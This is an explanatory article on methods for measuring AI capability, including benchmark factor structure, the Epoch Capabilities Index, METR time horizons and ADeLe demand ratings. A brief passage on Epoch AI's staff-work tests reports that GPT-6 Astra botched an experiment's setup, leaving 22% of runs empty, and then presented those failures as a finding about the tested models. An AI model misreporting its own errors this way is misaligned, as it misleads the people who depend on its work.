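| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
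| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared then, separating models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a lot.

Four models are far too few to show this. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so even unrelated scores on four tests would give the first component roughly 60% of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that the data from this period cannot support a statistical test and calls the second factor a descriptive observation. When Krakauer pooled the models from all periods, the first component's share stayed above 90% throughout and ended at 93%.

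The earlier part of the decline has somewhat better support. When a fifth test, made up of difficult science questions, was added, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, each of which included seven models. Krakauer obtained the same 77% by pooling all the periods and removing the general upward trend over time. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers specialising in different things.

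Another explanation is that the tests had become too easy. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. Scores differ less when models cluster near the top of a scale, so correlations can weaken even if the relationships between abilities haven't changed. With seven models, one unusual system can also change the correlations a lot. Still, the figures suggest that a general factor estimated from several generations of models will overstate how closely abilities are correlated among models released at about the same time.

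### Do economic benchmarks measure something separate?

Some benchmarks now imitate paid work, and companies use them to choose models. A separate "economic" score is worth reporting if it gives buyers information that a general score does not. *One Capability or Many?* examined whether it does in 2026, using two kinds of test. The structural test checks whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. The predictive test checks whether several factors, estimated from the other benchmarks, predict economic scores better than a single average does.

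The data came from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of July 6, 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each consisting of one model under one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Of these, 421 had enough scores to qualify, and the main results use the 96 that had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, which sets computer tasks; and two in which a model helps simulated customers.

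The study fixed its predictions and thresholds in advance, which made it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards. Its records date the plan to 59 minutes before data collection, but these are ordinary file records, not entries in a public registry.

| Prediction | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor has over 50% of the common variance | 74.5% | Yes |
| Release date explains at least 30% of the first factor, and more than of any other | 50.5% | Yes |
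| Removing the trend over time lowers the first factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | No |
| The economic benchmarks then form their own factor | Only one factor remains | No |
| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | Squared error falls by 0.037 | Yes, with some methods |

The third prediction failed by a tenth of a point, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data barely constrain its size. When the study kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. The threshold came from the misreading of Kearns, and the study left it unchanged after finding the mistake.

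The structural result was negative because parallel analysis kept only one factor. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, well below the required 1.57, which random data of the same size would exceed only about one time in twenty. A single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition, so the 74.5% figure comes from an analysis with three factors, a number that no rule selected.

With the trend over time removed, all four economic benchmarks in that three-factor analysis did load mainly on the same factor, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But so did a knowledge benchmark that penalises false answers (0.69), which the study classed as academic, and a difficult programming benchmark (0.82), which the original plan classed as economic but the final analysis moved to scientific coding. Calling the factor "economic" would therefore be misleading even if the factor were real.

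For the predictive test, the study took one economic benchmark at a time and estimated factors from the other eleven benchmarks. It trained a prediction method on four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the benchmark's scores for the remaining fifth, repeating this until every configuration had a prediction. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in economic scores, and three factors raised this to 81%. The improvement of 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5) was small but probably not due to chance. With one configuration per model, it was 3.8 points.

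That result used ridge regression, which adds up weighted scores while keeping the weights small. Another linear method gave an improvement of 0.036. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cutoffs, using several factors instead increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were also less accurate overall, perhaps because 96 cases are too few for them, so the linear result deserves more weight. Still, the plan had not specified which method would count, so the support for this prediction depends on that choice.

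The improvement also extended beyond economic work. With ridge regression, several factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks by an average of 0.048, slightly more than for the economic ones. The study also withheld only one benchmark at a time, so when it withheld an economic benchmark, the other three could help predict it.

### When the two tests of validity disagree

The structural and predictive tests can disagree without either being wrong. In the earlier example with two mathematics tests and two law tests, both Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis keep one factor. But the simple average of tests 2, 3 and 4 explains only about 48% of the variance in test 1, while a prediction that weights them separately explains about 65%, because it relies mostly on the other mathematics test. The second ability explains too little variance to count as a separate factor under either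 rule, but enough to improve the prediction.

Something similar probably happened with the economic benchmarks. A separate factor has to explain more variance than a factor from random data would, which is hard with 96 cases, while an improvement in prediction only has to be reliably above zero.

A reader can conclude that one overall score captures most of the differences between these models but misses some useful information, which is a reason to publish the separate scores. These findings do not establish an "economic capability" or show that the economic benchmarks are redundant. To find out whether those benchmarks add anything of their own, researchers could withhold all four at once, or check whether they predict how well models do real, independently assessed professional work.

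A company choosing a model for office work has good reason to look at the benchmark closest to its own tasks. It should also compare models released at about the same time, because a ranking that mixes old and new models mostly reflects their release dates.

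## What a single capability number measures

Most readers of benchmark results see one number for each model. Artificial Analysis averages test scores, Epoch AI estimates the ability that would best explain them, and METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. All three organizations use their number to describe general capability, but they define it differently.

### A weighted average

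The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average. In the current version, 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25%.

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | Long business projects (15%), tasks across several office apps (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
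| Coding | Changes to open-source software (15%), tasks at a computer's command line (10%) |
| Science | Scientific tasks at the command line (15%), research-level physics (10%) |
| General | Factual questions (15%), hard questions on many subjects (10%) |

Raschka, who writes about language models, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, whose published total of 26.0 is almost exactly the average of its four category scores. The model scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category, which average 26.05.

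The weights amount to a definition of intelligence. From June to August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 34% to the category it now calls knowledge work, 24% each to coding and science, and 18% to the general category, to emphasise work with tools. With those weights, the same four category scores would give Mistral Large 4 a total of 27.2. A one-point difference can matter near the top, where the three leading models scored 50, 49 and 48 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026.

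For the business projects, the score is based on comparisons between models rather than the percentage of correct answers. Judges compare the models' work in pairs, and the results are used to calculate an Elo rating, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A model that gains 200 rating points therefore gains 0.1, or 10 points out of 100, on this test and 1.5 points on the index. A different divisor would change both gains, and Artificial Analysis says it may update the 500 and the 2,000 as models improve.

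The index also measures propensities. A third of the weight for factual questions goes to how well a model avoids making up answers, so a model could gain points by declining more often to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

Changes to the tests make totals from different versions hard to compare. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis benchmark dropped three older tests, including the AIME, and added three new ones. The highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By August 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63. Comparing this with the 73 from 2025 would wrongly suggest that the best models had become worse. Changes to the grading can also affect totals. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade the answers, scores rose slightly while the rankings stayed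 largely the same.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response models can put results from different tests on one scale. Educational researchers developed them to compare students who had taken different exams. The models predict success from the test taker's ability and the difficulty of the question or test.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the method to 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, so a simple average would have compared models on different tests. Their work became the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The formula is

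expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly the expected score changes as C moves away from D.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the calculation for ARC-AGI is:

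1. Subtract the difficulty: 150 − 145.4 = 4.6.
2. Multiply by the slope: 4.6 × 0.21 = 0.966.
3. Put the result into the formula: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.966)) = 1 / 1.38, or about 72%.

With WeirdML's slope, the second step gives 0.368 and the expected score is 59%.

| Model's ECI | Expected WeirdML score | Expected ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

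A gain of ten index points raises a model's score by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty, but it is less useful for models far above or below that level, since they all score close to 100% or 0%.

An index value is not a score on any particular benchmark. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini has an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of about 142. The model scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

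The method can also compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose model A takes only an easy test and model B only a hard one, both tests have a slope of 0.1, and both models score 73%. A third model takes both tests and scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. According to the formula, this model is 10 points above the easy test and 10 points below the hard one, so the hard test is 20 points harder. Model B is therefore 20 points more capable than model A.

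This inference depends on the third model being equally good at both kinds of task. If its developer trained it specifically for the hard test, the test will look easier than it is, and the estimate for model B will be too low. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model's capabilities. They used one for simplicity, to see whether the results would still be informative.

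### What fixes the scale

Benchmark scores cannot determine where zero falls on the capability scale or how large its units are. If every capability and difficulty rose by 100, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would all the predictions. Doubling the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged.

Someone has to choose the scale's zero point and unit, as Celsius did for temperature, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, a difference of 46%. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes the difference 15%.

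Epoch AI periodically updates its data and re-estimates every model's score. The two anchor models' scores stay fixed, but any other model's score can change even if that model hasn't answered any new questions. If Epoch AI added several programming tests, for example, models that are good at programming would tend to rise relative to the others. If GPT-5, one of the anchors, did unusually well on the new tests, the underlying gap between the anchors would grow. Because that gap is always set to 20 points, the published gaps between other models would shrink.

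Estimates of a new test's difficulty can also be temporarily wrong. Ho and colleagues think theirs were probably too high for the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. Scores near zero show that a test is hard but give little information about how hard.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described plans to keep the two anchors as benchmarks change and to let users choose their own subset of tests. Indices that share a formula are not necessarily comparable, however. Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI that relies mostly on Anthropic's own benchmarks, and the profile *Epoch AI* warns against comparing that version's scores directly with public ECI scores.

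Some capability indices cover a single subject, such as mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model scoring 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model scoring 160 overall. The subject scores cannot show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at other subjects, because Epoch AI adjusts each subject's scale to match the general one.

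### Task length as a measure of ability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) uses human working time as its scale, which is easier to interpret. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people typically take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

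A horizon of 50 minutes describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model can work. The model might finish them in five minutes.

The calculation resembles an item response model in which human time replaces the estimated difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

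The choice of 50% matters a great deal. METR found that horizons for 80% success were roughly five times shorter, which implies that β is about 0.86. For a model with a 50-minute horizon, the formula then gives:

| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 minutes |
| 80% | 10 minutes |
| 95% | About 1.6 minutes |
| 99% | About 14 seconds |

The last two rows depend on the assumed shape of the curve, and real models may fail on short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. Still, the table shows why the same model can seem impressive to a programmer who checks every result but useless to a company that wants to run it unsupervised.

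The horizon also depends on the kind of task and on which people METR times. The 2025 paper reported much lower performance on "messier" tasks, which have less structure. Beginners would take longer than experts, so timing beginners would give every model a longer horizon even though no model had improved.

Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time would not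 necessarily mean that models were improving at a constant rate.

### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, testers need tasks that it often fails. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. By then, the leading models were close to completing nearly all of them.

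METR's time-horizon estimates became much less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a difference of over two years of progress at the original doubling rate. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR had few very long tasks, and it had guessed the human time for many of them instead of measuring it.

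The uncertainty is smaller for earlier models. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models using a revised set of tasks, and the new figures were generally within the original intervals (METR, 2026).

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a larger update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also covers a separate index called the MCI. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the update. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and tasks that are more open-ended.

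Long tasks are expensive to time, since someone has to pay an expert for days or weeks of work. With open-ended tasks, no program can check whether the result is good. In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. Developers can train a model through trial and error when a computer can check its answers, but this is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. A longer time horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can choose a good research question, even if both would take a person equally long.

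### Rank and distance

Someone choosing the better of two models needs only their order. Someone asking how fast AI is improving, or whether progress is speeding up, also needs the distances between models to be right. Three successive models that score 1, 2 and 3 on one scale could score 1, 2 and 10 on another. The order is the same, but the two improvements are equal on the first scale, while on the second the later improvement is eight times as large as the earlier one.

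*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how quickly the price of using AI models fell between January 2025 and July 2026, after allowing for improvements in quality. It measures quality with an item response model fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Ten older benchmarks, called anchors, have scores from both earlier and later models and are used to place those models on the same scale.

In one version of Zhu's analysis, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but the models also became much more capable. Based on the higher public list prices of better models, the extra capability was worth 0.96 a year in log price. The quality-adjusted log price therefore changed by 0.07 − 0.96 = −0.89 a year, which means the quality-adjusted price fell by about 59% a year.

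Zhu then checked the anchors for signs of contamination. The main planned check did not work for seven of the ten because they were older than nearly all the models. In a secondary check of nine anchors, six seemed easier or harder than expected depending on the model's year, which is consistent with leaked questions. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but reduced the estimated annual decline in log price from 0.89 to 0.38, which means prices fell by about 32% a year rather than 59%.

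The spacing between the models changed, but their order barely did, and the average price stayed the same. On the original scale, a model one standard deviation more capable typically had a log price 1.00 higher. On the new scale, the difference was only 0.48, so the same analysis gave a much lower value for the models' improvement.

The size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats uncertainty about each model's capability:

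| Treatment of uncertainty | Yearly fall with all anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use each estimate as if it were exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Move uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The difference could be zero under the last method, which Zhu had chosen in advance. That method tends to understate the link between capability and price, while the first ignores the uncertainty. Zhu does not know which of the three is right, so the exact effect is unclear, but a near-perfect match between two rankings does not guarantee that they imply the same rate of change.

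Rankings may also help explain why flawed benchmarks have been so useful. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Both of the article's historical examples compare approaches. In 1987, a speech recognition benchmark showed that the most advanced AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. In 2012, a neural network easily beat its rivals on ImageNet. Researchers could learn from either result which approach to pursue, without knowing whether the scores had equal units.

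Forecasts depend on the spacing between capability scores, and small errors in that spacing can change a forecast substantially. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, and that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another. They also found a formula for converting capability into a time horizon, in which each extra unit multiplies the horizon by about 40. An error of 0.2 units would therefore roughly double or halve the predicted horizon.

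Claims that progress has accelerated depend on which tests go into the measure. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but noted that these measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers had focused and computers can check the answers. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

### How well one number predicts other results

The best defence of a single number is that it predicts results not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit the relation between capability and horizon, then tested it on the rest. Their capability estimate explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. Some benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, including FrontierMath at 97%, but with only about ten models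 in common, that figure could be luck.

The number also summarises the benchmarks fairly well, as the high correlations Epoch AI found between them suggest. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' formula explained an average of 81% of the variation between models.

A combined index can also stay useful longer than the individual benchmarks in it, which tend to become too easy within one to three years. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, so that test could not distinguish them, while much older models would all score zero on FrontierMath. An index that covers both tests can place all of these models on one scale. Epoch AI's index will remain "saturation-proof", as Epoch has called it, only as long as someone keeps adding harder tests, as METR's trouble with long tasks shows.

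Most of this evidence mixes old and new models, which strengthens the correlations between tests. The single number is less reliable for models of similar capability. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability estimate predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two developers had different priorities.

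Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Graders check each result against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

That does not mean AI was 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and removing tasks that models have mastered lowers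 the average.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer and older models on this kind of work. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the ECI. A high place on the index shows that a model does better than its rivals on benchmarks, but not whether its work is good enough for an employer to use.

Epoch AI's tasks come from one organisation, and a model's strengths can vary a lot between kinds of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They left out fields such as government and real estate, where they expected advanced AI to have less effect. GPT-6.2 Astra led overall despite being weak at software engineering, so a software company might reasonably choose a different model.

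## Rating questions by the abilities they require

A single capability score cannot show why a model failed a particular question. If a model gets a drug dose wrong, it may have lacked medical knowledge, miscalculated or misread the patient's notes. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is designed to distinguish between such causes. It rates every question on 18 scales, one for each kind of demand, and estimates a model's abilities on the same scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, introduced the method as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

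### Eighteen scales

Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other minds. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared online or in textbooks. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. For example, ten simple additions that must all be right have a higher volume than one addition but require no more quantitative reasoning.

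The method also records each question's unguessability, the chance that a random guess would be wrong. A multiple-choice question with four options has an unguessability of 75%.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes demand levels from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5+, and gives three example questions for each level. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a false-belief story, like the one about Ana's keys, might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

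OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and then reached a consensus. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index on which 1 is perfect and 0.7 is usually considered good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people before the consensus, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the consensus. They repeated the ratings with another model, DeepSeek-V3, which averaged 0.83, so the ratings do not depend much on the choice of GPT-4o.

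Individual ratings can still be wrong. GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters gave it a 0, perhaps because they regarded it as natural science. People and GPT-4o could also agree on a rating that is wrong for language models. For example, both might rate repeating nine digits as demanding, although it is easy for a model.

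It is also unclear what the levels mean in absolute terms. Zhou and colleagues base level l on a group of 10^l people having more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. By that standard, about 3% of people could meet a demand of 2, and 0.03% could meet a demand of 4. But young children can pass false-belief tests. The human raters and GPT-4o also both rated a question about enlarging a picture from 4 cm to 10 cm wide as a 2 for knowledge of formal sciences, and surely far more than 3% of adults could answer it. The levels seem to put questions in a sensible order, but a 4 on one scale may be a rarer achievement than a 4 on another.

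### From ratings to an ability of 4.3

Most questions make several demands at once, so a failure could be due to any of them. To estimate one ability, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand has a higher rating. They give three examples that are all rated 2 for identifying relevant information. A question about population has no rating above 2, so they use it to estimate that ability. They exclude the other two because a question about a man called Baron Todd is rated 3 on another scale and one about a 58-year-old patient is rated 5 for applied science.

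The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), describes a stricter rule than the paper's, under which every other rating must be lower. The difference matters when ratings are tied. Under the paper's rule, a question rated 4 for both logic and natural science counts toward both ability estimates, so failing it can lower both.

For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, the calculation of knowledge of natural sciences goes as follows:

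1. Apply the rule, which leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items.
2. Calculate the model's success rate at each demand level. The items are at levels 2 to 5.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which falls as the demand rises. Each level counts equally, except that levels with fewer than 100 items count for less.
4. Find the demand at which the curve predicts 50% success. For this model it is 4.3, which becomes its ability.

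A model with an ability of 4.3 should get about half of the questions right at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5, so an ability of 4.3 doesn't mean that the model can answer everything up to that level.

The model's average accuracy on the 3,785 items is 62%. Zhou and colleagues consider adding 500 more copies of each of the 699 items at level 5. Nearly all the items would then be hard, and the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at level 5, the curve and the ability score of 4.3 would stay the same. Testing more models would not change the ability score either, whereas the factors and capability indices discussed earlier can shift when the sample of models changes.

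Repeating old items is an easy test, however. New items at level 5 might also require difficult logic, and if the model failed more of them for that reason, its estimated knowledge of natural sciences would drop. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, under their rule, the results depend on how the demands are correlated in their collection of items.

The highest abilities also depend on an assumption about the curve. The method adds an imaginary point at level 20, where it assumes every model always fails, and gives this point half of the total weight in the fit. Since the rubrics do not distinguish levels above 5, an ability of 6 or 7 is an extrapolation. OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models in the preprint, got 84% of all items right and had abilities in this range.

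The 18 abilities together form a model's ability profile. Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better at logic and mathematics, at identifying relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. The evidence for that last result is thin. The curves for modelling minds use only 343 items for the OpenAI and Llama models but 1,237 for the DeepSeek models, so the comparison across developers isn't based on the same questions.

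### Why did the model fail?

To show how a profile could explain a failure, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with four abilities, at levels (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question whose demands on them are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model meets the first, third and fourth demands, but its second ability is at level 2 and the question requires level 4. They predict that the model will fail and attribute the failure to the second ability.

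This explanation assumes that strong abilities can't make up for a weak one. That is often true. For example, good arithmetic won't help a model that doesn't know which formula to use. But sometimes one ability can replace another, as when someone recognises a friend by voice without seeing their face.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes a simple calculation that makes the issue concrete. It estimates the chance of meeting each demand from the gap between the ability and the demand, using the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index with a slope of 1. In the example, the four chances are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Someone then has to decide how to combine them:

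| Rule for combining the four chances | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| Multiply them, as if the model had to meet each demand independently | 7% |
| Use only the lowest | 12% |
| Take the geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) | 52% |
| Take the ordinary average | 67% |

Only the first two rules clearly predict failure. Zhou and colleagues tried the geometric mean, the ordinary average and a rule in between, which was best at telling successes from failures. Ignoring guessing, that rule would give 57% on this example. The example shows that the profile and the demands aren't enough to predict a failure without a rule for how abilities combine. It doesn't show that their explanation is wrong, because the real calculation has 18 demands rather than four.

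Demand ratings can also help explain why researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether models can reason. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored close to 100% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of an olympiad benchmark called OlymMATH and 13.3% on the harder half. GSM8K's questions have low ratings for reasoning, while the easier olympiad problems mostly rate 3 and many more of the harder ones rate 4. A model whose success rate falls steeply between levels 3 and 4 could produce all three scores, so they don't have to mean that it can reason on one test but not another. The harder problems also rate somewhat higher for atypicality and volume, though Zhou and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the drop.

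Their answer to another dispute depends more on definitions. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper, tested models on puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Performance collapsed as the number of discs grew, which the paper presented as evidence of a limit on models' reasoning. Zhou and colleagues reply that adding discs mainly increases the volume of the task, while the ratings for reasoning stay around 2 to 4.

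The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs has 1,023 moves. Someone could reasonably argue that carrying out a procedure for that many steps without losing track is part of reasoning, but the rubrics count it as volume. Under that definition, the collapse is weak evidence about reasoning, but the ratings can't show that the definition is right.

### An audit of 14 benchmarks

If raters know what each item requires, they can check whether a benchmark measures what its designers say it does. In *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, the ADeLe Team audited 14 benchmarks this way. For each one, the team sorted the relevant abilities and other demands into three groups: claimed and measured, claimed but not measured, and measured but not claimed.

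| Benchmark | Dimensions listed | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| SciBench (university science problems) | 5 | 40% |
| Omni-Math (olympiad mathematics) | 6 | 33% |
| ChemLLMBench (chemistry) | 8 | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 6 | 17% |
| Math (from the LiveBench suite) | 6 | 17% |
| Nine others, including the SAT and LSAT | 2 to 6 each | 0% |

The team does not state a formula, but all the percentages fit this one:

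validity = claimed and measured / (claimed and measured + claimed only + measured only).

SciBench's 40% therefore means that two of its five listed dimensions were both claimed and measured. It does not mean that 40% of the questions were valid or that 40% of the variation in scores came from the intended abilities. The team gives no cutoff for when a benchmark "measures" a dimension, but checks whether its items cover a wide range of demand levels on the intended scales and avoid demands on other scales.

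The formula penalises a benchmark as heavily for requiring abilities it doesn't claim to measure as for failing to measure abilities it does claim. A benchmark would get 40% if it measured both of the abilities it claimed but also required three others, or if it claimed five abilities and measured only two of them. In the first case, the designers might need simpler questions or a broader description of the benchmark. In the second, they would need new questions on the missing abilities.

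The result also depends on how finely the list divides abilities. MMLU-Pro's six dimensions are reasoning and five kinds of knowledge. If the audit treated knowledge as one dimension, there would be only two, and MMLU-Pro could score 0%, 50% or 100%, but not 17%.

Some of the zeros may reflect a poor match between the designers' terms and the 18 scales. Three of the nine benchmarks, TimeQA, TempReason and MenatQA, are meant to measure reasoning about when events happened. None of the scales covers reasoning about time, so someone had to translate that claim into other abilities, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, before checking it. Zhou and colleagues criticize TimeQA and TempReason more directly, for making demands that cover only a narrow range. Such a test can't distinguish a fairly good model from an excellent one, whatever its designers call the ability.

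The audit is most useful as a list of specific mismatches that someone can check. For example, the Civil Service Examination benchmark is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but its items also require considerable ability on most of the other scales. A low score could therefore have many causes.

### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict whether a model would get a particular question right. For each of the 15 models, they trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the model's past successes and failures. The forest takes a question's 18 ratings and its unguessability as input and outputs the probability that the model will get it right. It doesn't use the model's ability profile.

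They judged the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

There were three tests. In the first, the predictor had trained on other questions from the same tasks. In the second, the team withheld whole tasks, and in the third, whole benchmarks. The table shows averages across models, in which more accurate models count for more:

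| Information used by the predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Question text, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the Llama predictor did as well as the ratings-based predictor, but training it took about 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop. The ratings-based predictor did better on new material. The text-based predictors had probably learned patterns useful only in particular benchmarks, while the ratings describe any question in the same terms.

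The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, off by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. However, predictions for reasoning models got much worse on new benchmarks. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few very hard questions to show where the strongest models fail.

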